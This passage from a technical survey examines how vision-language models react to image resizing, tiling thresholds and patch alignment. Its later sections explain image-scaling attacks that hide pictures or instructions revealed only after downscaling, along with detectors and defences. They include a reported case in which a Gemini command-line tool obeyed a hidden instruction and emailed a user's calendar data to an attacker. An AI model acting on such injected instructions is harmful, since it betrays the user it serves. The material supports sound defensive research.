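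| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Strong upsampling lowered MMBench scores the most for every model, by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Strong elastic warping, which bends the picture locally, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. Resampling and geometric distortions accounted for about two thirds of the cases in which a model lost more than 10 points.

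The upsampling result is surprising because enlarging a picture by interpolation removes no detail. Even downsampling to 15% of the original width and height, which removes about 98% of the pixels, lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average. The published settings include the enlargement factors but not whether the software then cropped each picture back to its original dimensions. If it did, a sixfold enlargement would show only 1/36 of the scene.

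Gemma 3's results suggest that the images were cropped. The model's input size is normally fixed, so enlarging a whole picture first should make almost no difference, but accuracy fell by 32.1 points. Until someone checks whether the images were cropped, the 34-point figure is weak evidence about resizing itself. The results for glass blur and warping are not affected by this question.

How bad an image looks to a person poorly predicted how much scores fell. Strong JPEG compression lowered scores by less than a point in both families in the table. Weak glass blur, which slightly jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, and stronger settings often lowered them less. More blur may hide the jumbled detail, much as anti-aliasing removes detail that would otherwise mislead.

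Saxena and colleagues measured this mismatch by checking whether each distortion did more harm as its strength increased. The order was wrong in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. A random ordering of the three strengths would be wrong about 83% of the time, so strength does partly predict harm. Many of the distortions had almost no effect at any strength, and a difference of one or two questions can reverse the order.

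Extra reasoning did little to limit the loss of accuracy. Two Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering lost about 30 points on MMBench in their worst setting, much like the standard versions. On MMMU-Pro, their worst losses were 19 and 23 points, compared with 7 and 9 for the standard versions of the same size. The reasoning models started with higher accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so larger drops were possible.

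The study has its own metric called RCE, which stands for "relative corruption error" and differs from the RCE in Res-Bench. It divides the loss of accuracy by the amount that the picture had added in the first place:

relative corruption error = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on distorted images) / (accuracy on originals − accuracy without images)

On MMBench, strong upsampling removed 66% of the benefit of having a picture. Measuring the loss as a share of that benefit would help in resolution tests too, because a model that can answer without the picture will look stable at every size.

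### Evidence of small effects

Some studies have found that resolution has almost no effect on answers. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. It used three versions of every image, with the longer side at 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels, and found that the size made only a marginal difference.

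The answers were stable but mostly wrong, with the models averaging only 17% accuracy on the counting questions. About 76% of their answers matched the familiar version of the object, such as two legs for a chicken. A model that answers from memory should give the same answer when the picture shrinks.

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, November 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can handle small images. Its benchmark consists of generated 1024 × 1024 pictures that contradict common sense, such as a burning ice cube, with six questions about each. Each image gets the score of its worst answer, so one mistake is enough to fail. GPT-4.1 scored 60% at full size and remained almost stable as the images shrank. Llama-3.2-11B declined gradually, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 54% to 8.7% at 64 × 64 pixels, a size that gives it only about four visual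 tokens.

GPT-4.1's result also has limits. The reviewers removed images in which the answer depended on a small object, so the questions resemble the coarse tasks on which Res-Bench found flat curves. GPT-4.1 also wrote the original captions and questions, which may have helped it. The benchmark is recent, but GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025.

*VisTW* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on Taiwanese exam questions and on everyday photographs, such as restaurant menus and metro maps. Accuracy on the exam questions stayed steady from one eighth to four times the original image size. On the photographs, scores levelled off at about half the original size, and smaller copies did worse. The steady exam scores partly reflect weak models. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, one of the models in the resolution test, answered 33% of the exam questions correctly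 at the original size, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Vohra and Xu's tests give a more direct indication for models from late 2026, which still had trouble with very small text and small objects. Newer models should therefore show the same steep rise on text and small objects, although it may level off at a different size. Their accuracy on coarse questions may already be as flat as GPT-4o's was in 2024.

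## Why can a one-pixel resize change an answer?

A one-pixel resize hardly changes a picture, but it can change how a model divides the picture into tiles or tokens. The number of tiles or tokens must be whole, so the software has to round. Two almost identical images on either side of a rounding threshold can reach the model in very different forms.

### Where the jumps come from

MiniCPM-V is a family of small open models that cut images into tiles. For an image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, *MiniCPM-V* (2024) gives the ideal number of tiles as

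*N* = ⌈*W* × *H* / 448²⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A prime number of tiles fits only in a single row or column, so the software also considers *N* − 1 and *N* + 1 tiles. It then picks the grid whose shape best matches the image.

An image of 634 × 633 pixels has slightly fewer than 2 × 448² pixels, so *N* = 2. The family's Hugging Face code resizes this image to 644 × 630 and cuts it into two tall tiles. Adding one row of pixels makes the image square and raises *N* to 3, which allows four tiles. A 2 × 2 grid fits a square image exactly, so the code enlarges the image to 896 × 896. Digits 10 pixels tall stay at about 10 pixels with two tiles but grow to 14 with four.

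Other model families round differently. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* notes that InternVL uses an image's area only to break ties between grids that match its shape equally well. An A4 page is very close to a point where InternVL switches grids. Qwen's code, also on Hugging Face, rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels, so its jumps are much smaller. The token counts in the table include the overview image that MiniCPM-V and InternVL add.

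| Model family | One-pixel change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V | 634 × 633 to 634 × 634 | 2 tiles, 192 tokens | 4 tiles, 320 tokens |
| InternVL | 1076 × 1520 to 1077 × 1520 | 6 tiles, 1,792 tokens | 12 tiles, 3,328 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1000 × 657 to 1000 × 658 | 36 × 23 = 828 tokens | 36 × 24 = 864 tokens |

Few one-pixel resizes cross a switching point, but larger resizes often cross several. Halving an image 1,000 pixels high reduces the number of token rows in Qwen2.5-VL from 36 to 18.

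Xu, Yao and colleagues found signs of such jumps in OpenAI's GPT-4V in early 2024 (*LLaVA-UHD*). They resized one picture of circles to many sizes and asked the model 30 times at each size how many circles it contained. Most answers were correct at small sizes. Above a certain size most answers were 12, and at still larger sizes they were a mixture of 9, 12 and 16. The researchers suspected that GPT-4V cut large images into overlapping slices and counted some objects twice, but they could not inspect the slicing and left some of the pattern unexplained.

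### Resizes that switch the configuration and resizes that don't

When an answer flips at a switching point, either the switch or the change in pixels could have caused it. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues made two pairs of images from each source image. The images in a pair differ by one pixel in width or height, and the model answers the same question about both. The extra pixel switches the visual configuration in the crossing pair but not in the control pair, which is nearly the same size.

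Let *s* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The correctness-flip rate over *N* pairs, and the excess at switching points, are

CFR = (1/*N*) Σ |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Δ = CFR(crossing pairs) − CFR(control pairs)

Across seven open models and four benchmarks, the mean excess was 5.59 percentage points, or about one question in 18. It was largest for documents (7.3 points) and text in photographs (6.6), and smaller for charts (4.6) and general questions about photographs (3.8). Flips can correct wrong answers as well as introduce errors, so the excess measures instability rather than a loss of accuracy.

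The excess was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark and zero in the other, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 19. The two InternVL models had only 22 to 95 questions per benchmark, compared with 256 or 512 for the others. InternVL3-8B had the largest average excess, 10.5 points, but none of its four results was clearly different from zero. Without the InternVL models, the overall average excess falls to 4.9 points, so the main finding does not depend on them.

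Lin and colleagues ran both images of each crossing pair under both configurations, to separate the effect of the extra pixel from the effect of switching configurations. In all four model families tested this way, switching configurations on the same image flipped more answers than adding the pixel under the same configuration, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

A configuration has several parts, and this experiment can't show which of them matters most. In the MiniCPM-V example above, the switch enlarges the text, moves the tile borders and doubles the number of tokens that carry the detail.

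### Text the model could still read

A new configuration might cause a wrong answer by blurring or splitting the text the model needed. To check this, Lin and colleagues collected 300 errors that disappeared when they changed only the configuration. They kept the same visual tokens that had led to each wrong answer, but asked the model to read out part of the image instead of answering the question. Where necessary, they described the field to read or said where it was, without revealing its value.

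The models transcribed the needed text completely, including signs and units, in 178 of the 300 cases (59.3%). In one photograph, the number 24 appears below the name LOPEZ. MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered "24" with four tiles and "1" with two, but it read the 24 from the two-tile version when told where to look.

The needed information was therefore present in at least 59.3% of these errors, apart from any lucky guesses. The other 122 are less clear because a model can fail to read text that its tokens still contain.

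Lin and colleagues also tested whether the wrong answers depended on the right part of the image. A language model uses visual tokens through attention, which controls how much each token influences the next word. The researchers blocked attention to the tokens covering the text needed for the answer and recorded how often the output changed. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image. They used LLaVA-NeXT, an open model whose tokens are easy to match to regions of the image. The table shows the effect of blocking the needed text, minus the effect of the control.

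| Configuration | Original question | Told what to read |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Gives the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

When the model had to work out from the question what to read, it relied on the needed text much less in the configuration that led to the error. The difference nearly disappeared when the model was told what to read.

The probabilities of the generated words show the same pattern. Let *d* be the average drop in a token's log-probability after blocking, again minus the control. The subscripts G and B stand for the configurations with the good and bad answers, and Q and R for the original question and the reading task:

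*J* = (*d*_GQ − *d*_BQ) − (*d*_GR − *d*_BR)

For the key words of the output, *J* was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.4), which corresponds to a factor of about five in probability.

This is good evidence that the model failed to use text it could read, but it doesn't explain why the switch had that effect. A wrong answer such as "1" naturally depends little on the tokens that show "24". The sample was also small and came from a single model. All four percentages are multiples of 1/39, which suggests 39 errors.

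### How much help recovery needed

If the text is readable, the right help should correct the answer. Lin and colleagues tried increasingly strong help on the 178 readable cases and counted an error as corrected if any attempt succeeded.

| Help added | Newly corrected | Corrected so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model checks its answer | 33 | 18.5% |
| Annotations point to the needed field or place | 32 | 36.5% |
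| The model transcribes or describes the image before answering | 82 | 82.6% |
| Annotations or correct field values select the best part of the model's own text | 26 | 97.2% |

The 97.2% recovery rate relied on human annotations, which ordinary users' images lack. It also combines many attempts, so no single procedure achieved it. Some of the attempts behind the 82.6% figure used annotated cues too. Only the 18.5% from answer checking clearly needed no outside information about the image.

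### Lost evidence and unused evidence

These errors come from resizes that remove almost no detail. When a service shrinks a photograph heavily, lost detail should cause a larger share of the errors. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, measured how many errors lost detail causes. They collected 2,753 cases in which one of three open models answered wrongly, but answered correctly when it also received a sharp close-up of the relevant region. They then replaced the close-up with an enlargement of the pixels the model had already received, which adds tokens but no detail.

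Even when the model first received only a seventeenth of the original pixels, the enlargement corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1% to 3%. By the researchers' main measure, correcting 23% to 50% of the errors required new pixels, depending on the benchmark, with the highest share for text. When the first image had a quarter of the original pixels, the range fell to 12% to 23%. These shares are upper limits, because some of the remaining errors disappeared when the researchers enlarged the region further.

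Ge and colleagues gave the model its original tokens for the region again, without re-encoding it, and this corrected only 4% to 19% of the errors at the strongest reduction. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, models could read the text from unchanged tokens in 59.3% of errors. The results may differ because Lin and colleagues told the model what to read, while Ge and colleagues repeated the original question, and because Lin and colleagues' images had lost far less detail.

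Current commercial models show both problems. Vohra and Xu estimate that tiling only the photographs that Claude would otherwise shrink would add 8.3 to 8.5 points of accuracy, a little over half of the gain from tiling every photograph. The rest comes from photographs that Claude already receives at full size.

Some of the unused detail reaches the vision encoder's output. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the colours in a grid of coloured cells. With three colours and a 12 × 12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of the cells right, about what guessing would give. A small network trained on the output of the same model's vision encoder recovered every cell of a 32 × 32 grid. However, a network trained for one task can extract information that the language model never learned to use.

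### Edges that fall between patches

Even without a configuration switch, a small resize can move the edges in a picture relative to the patch grid. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) gave models images of grids of randomly coloured squares, usually 6 × 6, and asked for the size of the grid while varying the width of the squares. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 dropped sharply when the squares were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, all multiples of 14. For Qwen3-VL-30B, which uses 16-pixel patches, the drops came at 48, 64 and 80 pixels.

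At these widths every edge falls exactly between two patches, so each patch contains a single flat colour and the model has to infer the edges by comparing patches. If the squares are one pixel wider, many patches contain part of an edge and counting becomes easier.

Alignment has the opposite effect when the task is to read colours, so no single alignment is best for every question. Zhang and colleagues found that a trained network recovered a cell's colour more accurately when the cell lay entirely inside one patch than when a patch boundary cut through it.

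Both studies used artificial grids, whose sharp, evenly spaced edges can all line up with the patches at once. This rarely happens in photographs. *SmoothShift* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary images stayed fairly stable when the pixels shifted relative to the patch grid. Tables, forms and screenshots contain more regular lines than photographs, so they are probably more vulnerable.

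### What smoothing can and cannot change

Smoothing can reduce answer flips caused by changes in pixel values because it prevents aliasing. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, these flips were less common than flips caused by the configuration.

MiniCPM-V's code chooses the tile grid from an image's width and height alone, so smoothing the image cannot change the size at which the grid switches. A 634 × 633 image gets two tiles, and a 634 × 634 image gets four. A resizing method could satisfy every scale-space axiom and still allow this jump.

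Blurring an image could partly counter the problem of edges between patches, because it spreads each edge into the patches on both sides. With a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 1 pixel, the pixels next to the boundary change by 31% of the difference between the two colours, and those one step further in change by 7%. The blur has to be this wide when the model cuts the image into patches. If the software blurs a photograph by 1 pixel and then shrinks it to a quarter of its width, only a quarter of a pixel of blur remains. GPT-4o showed no regular drops on the plain grids. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues mention strong anti-aliasing as one possible reason, although resizing every image to a fixed size would also explain it.

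Smoothing cannot restore lost detail, and too much smoothing removes more. It also does not address the 178 errors in which the model could already read the text it needed. Blurring the image slightly might change the answer by chance, but the model would still have to connect the question to the right part of the image.

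## How do image-scaling attacks work, and what stops them?

The answer flips described so far were accidents. In an image-scaling attack, someone deliberately makes an image that shows one thing at full size and another after downscaling, so the model answers about a different picture from the one a person approved.

There are two kinds of image-scaling attack. A skipped-pixel attack exploits a resizer that ignores most of the source pixels. A texture-masked attack hides coarse content behind fine texture that any good resizer removes. Anti-aliased resizing is therefore a strong defence against skipped-pixel attacks but does not stop texture-masked ones.

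### Pixels that the resizer skips

When nearest-neighbour resampling shrinks an image by a factor of 4, it copies one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and discards the other 15. A 4000 × 3000 photograph becomes a 1000 × 750 copy that depends on only 750,000 of the original 12 million pixels. If an attacker replaces those pixels with pixels from a different picture, the small copy shows that picture. The photograph's other pixels are unchanged, so a person may notice nothing, or only a faint regular speckle.

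*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the default resizers in the popular machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable to image-scaling attacks. In the paper's main example, a picture of a sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when it is scaled down.

They also attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which did not disclose how they resized images. This secrecy gave little protection because there were only about 600 plausible combinations of size, library and kernel, and the researchers could test them all within minutes. They then made 935 images that showed a sheep only after downscaling. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

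Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the weakness to its cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). Let *β* be the factor by which the software shrinks the width and height, and *σ* the width of the kernel in source pixels. The share *r* of source pixels that affect the small copy is then limited by

*r* ≤ *σ*² / *β*²

An attacker can reduce this share by using a larger source image, which raises *β*. The table gives the limit for kernels that the software does not stretch, and for area resampling, whose width always equals the shrink factor.

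| Kernel | Width *σ* | Largest share used at factor 4 | At factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, unstretched | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, unstretched | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area | *β* | 100% | 100% |

The share of source pixels actually used can be lower. When bilinear resampling with an unstretched kernel shrinks an image by a factor of exactly 3 in each dimension, each new pixel is centred on a source pixel and copies it, so the kernel uses one source pixel in nine, below the formula's maximum of four in nine.

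An attacker wants the small copy to show a chosen picture and the large image to look innocent. Quiring and colleagues tested both goals on photographs from ImageNet. The small copy nearly always showed the chosen picture, even with Pillow, which stretches its kernels. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear kernel.

The libraries differed in how well they let an attacker hide the picture. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what the large images showed. With the unstretched kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the hidden pictures went unnoticed once the shrink factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's stretched bilinear and bicubic kernels, the participants always noticed the hidden picture. Stretching the kernel therefore makes the picture very hard to hide, although an attacker can still make an image that shrinks to it.

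### From wrong labels to hidden instructions

With a vision-language model, the hidden content can be an instruction that the model follows as if the user had written it. Placing such text in a model's input is called prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports successful attacks combining prompt injection with image scaling on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

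In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The downscaled copy contained an instruction, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

The command-line tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, added to the problem because its default configuration approved every action without asking the user. The tool also showed no preview of the reduced image. Vertex AI Studio was more misleading because it displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one.

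Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on real products but gave no success rates, so its demonstrations don't establish how reliable the attack was. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates between 84.5% and 91% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used only 20 images and its figures are inconsistent. These results are also more than a year old. The large providers' guides don't name their resampling kernels, so they don't show whether current services still skip pixels.

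### Making every pixel count

Averaging makes a hidden picture much harder to disguise. Suppose all 16 pixels in a block have a brightness of 200, and an attacker wants the new pixel to have a brightness of 50. With nearest-neighbour resampling, the attacker only has to change one pixel. Area resampling averages the whole block, so the attacker has to change 12 of the 16 pixels, even if they are made completely black.

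Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks specifically for area resampling. Both produced the intended small copy every time but largely overwrote the original picture. The average difference between the original and the attack image corresponded to about 95 brightness levels out of 255 for one method and 118 for the other. The researchers counted anything above about 45 as a failure to hide the change. They then made the task easier by choosing, for each hidden picture, the large photograph that most resembled it when shrunk. The differences fell to about 40 and 64 levels, but the hidden picture was still visible in every case.

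They also adapted the attack to Pillow's stretched kernels by allowing large changes to only a few pixels. It failed on all 120 image pairs for the bilinear kernel. For the bicubic kernel, it produced the intended small copy once, but the full-size image showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured the effect of turning on anti-aliasing in TensorFlow. Each of 1,000 test images was 2000 × 2000 pixels and contained a hidden picture intended for the Inception classifier, which takes 299 × 299 images. A second classifier, VGG16, takes 224 × 224 images. The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction was correct.

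| Images and resizing | Inception: large picture | Inception: hidden picture | VGG16: large picture | VGG16: hidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Attacked, default | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Clean, anti-aliased | 85.0% | – | 69.0% | – |
| Attacked, anti-aliased | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

Anti-aliasing reduced recognition of the hidden picture to chance and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 points. The VGG16 results also show how specific the attack is to input size. An image made for 299 pixels never revealed its hidden picture at 224, but the stray pixels still halved VGG16's accuracy on the large picture. Anti-aliasing restored most of that lost accuracy.

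Quiring and colleagues recommend area resampling when its equal weighting of pixels does not harm later processing. Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm is not a robust approach. The two groups may disagree partly because they tried to hide different things. Quiring and colleagues had to reproduce a whole photograph in the small copy, whereas Trail of Bits hid instructions, which only have to be legible. The photograph results may therefore overstate how well averaging protects against hidden text.

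### Repairing the pixels before the resize

For operators who cannot replace their resizer, Quiring and colleagues propose repairing the image before resizing it. Given the kernel and the target size, software can work out which source pixels the resizer will use. It replaces each one with either the median of the surrounding pixels or one of them picked at random, excluding any that the resizer will also use.

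Both versions stopped all the standard attacks and largely restored the correct answer. Area resampling restores it less reliably because the altered pixels still contribute to its averages. After median repair, the classifier gave the original photograph's label for at least 99.6% of attack images. Random repair is faster but noisier, and recovered the label for 88% to 98% of them, depending on the kernel and library.

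To get past the median, an attacker also has to change many of the surrounding pixels. The defence held until the attacker could alter about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and altering even 20% left clear traces.

But these tests also involved hiding a whole picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) combined pixel skipping with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a model fail. Its attack concentrated the changes in the pixels the resizer used. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs on which one version of the attack fooled a classifier, with the same limit on the size of the changes throughout.

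| Attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example, no use of the resizer | 33% | 53% |
| Attack through an undefended resizer | 74% | 90% |
| Attack through median repair | 39% | 67% |

Median repair removed most, but not all, of the attacker's advantage. An attacker can still shift a median slightly by altering only the few pixels whose values lie between the old median and the new one. Such small shifts are enough to create an adversarial example, though not to replace a sheep with a wolf.

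Gao and colleagues found the same kind of gap in three early attack detectors. Of the five defences they tested, only random repair left attackers no advantage. It picks neighbours at random, which gives every pixel in the neighbourhood the same influence on average, so attackers have no especially influential pixels to exploit. Area resampling gives pixels equal influence directly, so it should also close the gap. Neither defence stops ordinary adversarial examples, which don't depend on resizing.

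### Detecting an attack

Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that someone attempted it. Someone checking a public image collection for tampering needs a detector, as does an operator who cannot change their software. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared two approaches to detection in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*.

Frequency detectors look for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. Changes at every fourth pixel add waves at 1/4 and 1/2 cycle per pixel, as in the earlier aliasing example with black and white pixels. These waves appear as peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, and a detector can calculate their expected positions from the image size and the target size. It needs these positions because ordinary photographs also contain peaks, for example from a car's radiator grille. An older detector that only counted peaks did no better than chance.

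Spatial detectors compare an image's pixels with those of an altered copy, made either by shrinking the image and enlarging it again or by repairing the pixels that the resizer would use. A large difference suggests an attack.

The table gives average detection accuracy; guessing would score 50%. The researchers set each threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of clean images. In the last column, the attack added only a black square covering 225 of the small copy's 50,176 pixels.

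| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small square added |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: distance from expected peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Frequency: strength at expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Spatial: median repair | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Spatial: shrink and enlarge | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Spatial: repair, compared patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |

A hidden line of text would probably fall between these two cases, since it changes more than a small square but leaves much of the picture unchanged.

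The ranking changes when attackers know about the detector. Attackers who altered the frequency spectrum reduced the accuracy of the peak-distance method to 62%, while 99% of their images still fooled the classifier. The 2023 study argues that spatial methods are harder to evade, because enlarging the small copy cannot hide the content that shrinking revealed. Its evidence for the repair methods comes from the earlier tests of the filters, and it includes no new adaptive attacks on the spatial detectors. It also acknowledges that an attacker might evade the patch-by-patch version by spreading a change over several patches. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds of detector together, alongside prevention.

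### Content hidden behind texture

A texture-masked attack works even if the resizer skips no pixels. The hidden text consists of broad, faint shapes, which busy, fine texture obscures at full size. Downscaling removes the texture and leaves the shapes, as in a hybrid image, and anti-aliasing only removes the texture more cleanly.

Zhao and colleagues used an image generator to make 300 test pictures of this kind, each 512 × 512 pixels. They finished the pictures before testing them on four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe each picture and any text in it, once at full size and once after downscaling. Another model, given only the descriptions, judged whether they contained the hidden instruction.

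| Size of small copy | Shrink factor | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels, the success rates for the four models ranged from 54% to 63%. They differed more at 128 pixels, from 7% for Gemini to 31% for Claude.

Part of the decline follows from the definition of success. An attack succeeds only if the model misses the instruction at 512 pixels and finds it in the smaller copy, which becomes less likely as the two copies become more alike. Some of the remaining 5.6% may be ordinary variation between answers. Running the 512-pixel test twice would show how often a model misses the text the first time and finds it the second.

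The practical risk depends on how far real systems shrink images. The services described earlier would not shrink a 512-pixel picture, and they usually keep large photographs well above 336 pixels. But the study always started from 512 pixels, so we can't tell from it whether the final size or the shrink factor matters more. If the shrink factor matters more, very large uploads could still be a problem.

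A model can also report a hidden instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and let two AI agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases, up from 37.3% in the baseline condition, and GPT-4o in 30.3%, up from 12.7%. But Gemini took actions that served the attacker in only 4.0% of cases, up from 2.3%, and GPT-4o in 3.7%, up from 1.7%. With 300 cases each, these are increases from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance.

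### Why filtering fails and comparison helps

Zhao and colleagues tested several simple defences on a separate set of 100 pictures, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without a defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 67% with area resampling, a 3 × 3 median filter or a light Gaussian blur. It was 69% with JPEG compression followed by area resampling, and 68% when parts of the picture were randomly masked.

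The Gaussian blur used in the test, with a standard deviation of one pixel, is too weak to remove the hidden text. The finest stripes that a 64-pixel copy can represent repeat every 16 pixels in the 512-pixel original, and this blur leaves 93% of their contrast. A blur strong enough to remove the text would also remove the main shapes of the picture, because both occupy the same range of frequencies.

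ScaleGuard, the researchers' own defence, compares what is legible at different sizes instead of filtering the image. It works as follows:

1. It takes one view of the image at 512 pixels.
2. It makes nine smaller views, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos).
3. It compares the text found in the smaller views with the text found in the large one.
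4. It rejects the image if text that is missing from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones.

This is monotone refinement applied to text. A smaller copy may lose words but must not gain any. Two thresholds determine how similar the transcripts from the small views must be and how many views must agree. The researchers chose both thresholds using 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then kept them fixed for the tests below.

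| Test | Attack images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the defence | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Attacker adapts to the defence | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

In the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the detector and retrained the image generator on images that had evaded it. ScaleGuard then rejected 27.5% of all attack images, down from 40%. But the new images also succeeded less often when there was no defence. Of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, ScaleGuard stopped 26 of 43 (about 60%) in the first test and 11 of 17 (about 65%) in the adaptive test. The study tried only one round of retraining, and a determined attacker could repeat it many times.

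The success rates also depend heavily on how strictly the judge compares the text. When a second judge accepted only exact matches, the defence still reduced success, from 15.7% to 5.7% for the unaware version and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the adaptive attack. However, the adaptive result is based on only seven successful attacks without the defence and three with it.

The check rejected none of the 110 clean images, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence. The clean images were also matched to the attack images, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate on receipts, signs or screenshots. On those, a model might miss some words at full size and read them in a smaller copy, as models sometimes do without any attack. The check requires ten views of every image, which adds computation.

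ScaleGuard would probably miss many skipped-pixel attacks. Lohn's hidden picture was clear at exactly 299 pixels but not at 224, so ScaleGuard's views at 256, 128 and 64 pixels would be unlikely to reveal it. ScaleGuard can catch such an attack only if one of its views matches the copy that the service gives the model, made with the same size and kernel.

### Previews, size limits and permissions

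Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not downscaling images at all, since the hidden picture appears only when the image is resized. If a service must transform an image, Trail of Bits advises showing the user exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line tools.

A preview can expose both kinds of attack if it shows the actual pixels. Xiao and colleagues found that hidden pictures can also appear when a web browser rescales an image, and warned that different browsers may display the same file differently. A preview could therefore mislead the user if the browser resizes it again. Previews also need someone to look at them, so they don't work for an agent that browses hundreds of pages unattended.

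Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be limiting what a model may do. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action, such as sending private data, without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation would have blocked the calendar theft regardless of how the image was resized, and it also protects against instructions visible in the original image.

### What anti-aliased resizing removes and what it leaves

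The table compares the defences against the two mechanisms. None of the studies above tested the 2023 detectors on texture-masked images or ScaleGuard on skipped-pixel attacks, so those entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Defence | Skipped-pixel attack | Texture-masked attack |
|---|---|---|
| Area resampling or stretched kernels | Makes the hidden picture visible at full size | No effect |
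| Repair of the pixels used | Stops hidden pictures; the median version leaves room for tiny changes | Unlikely to help, since a median filter had no effect |
| Frequency detectors | Very accurate, but attackers can evade them | Unlikely to help, since there are no regularly spaced changes |
| Spatial detectors | Accurate for whole pictures, weaker for small changes | Unlikely to help, since ordinary texture also disappears in the small copy |
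| ScaleGuard | Works only if one view matches the real resize | Stops about 60% of successful attacks |
| Preview of the exact copy | Helps if someone checks it | Helps if someone checks it |
| Refusing oversized images | Removes the resize | Removes the resize |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

After area resampling, the small copy contains only coarse structure from the large picture, which a person could see by stepping back. An attacker can no longer hide a picture in a small fraction of the pixels, but can still cover it with texture.

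The protection also depends on using anti-aliasing in every resize before the model. If a website shrinks a picture with nearest-neighbour resampling and a model provider later shrinks it again with anti-aliasing, the first resize has already turned the hidden picture into ordinary coarse content, which no later filter can separate from the rest of the image.

Anti-aliasing also fails to stop attacks in the opposite direction. Someone who wants a moderation system to miss a detail can put it in fine structure, which anti-aliasing is designed to average out. For example, Cakiroglu and colleagues made pairs of different images that become identical when shrunk.

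## Can a network be built or trained to be consistent across scales?

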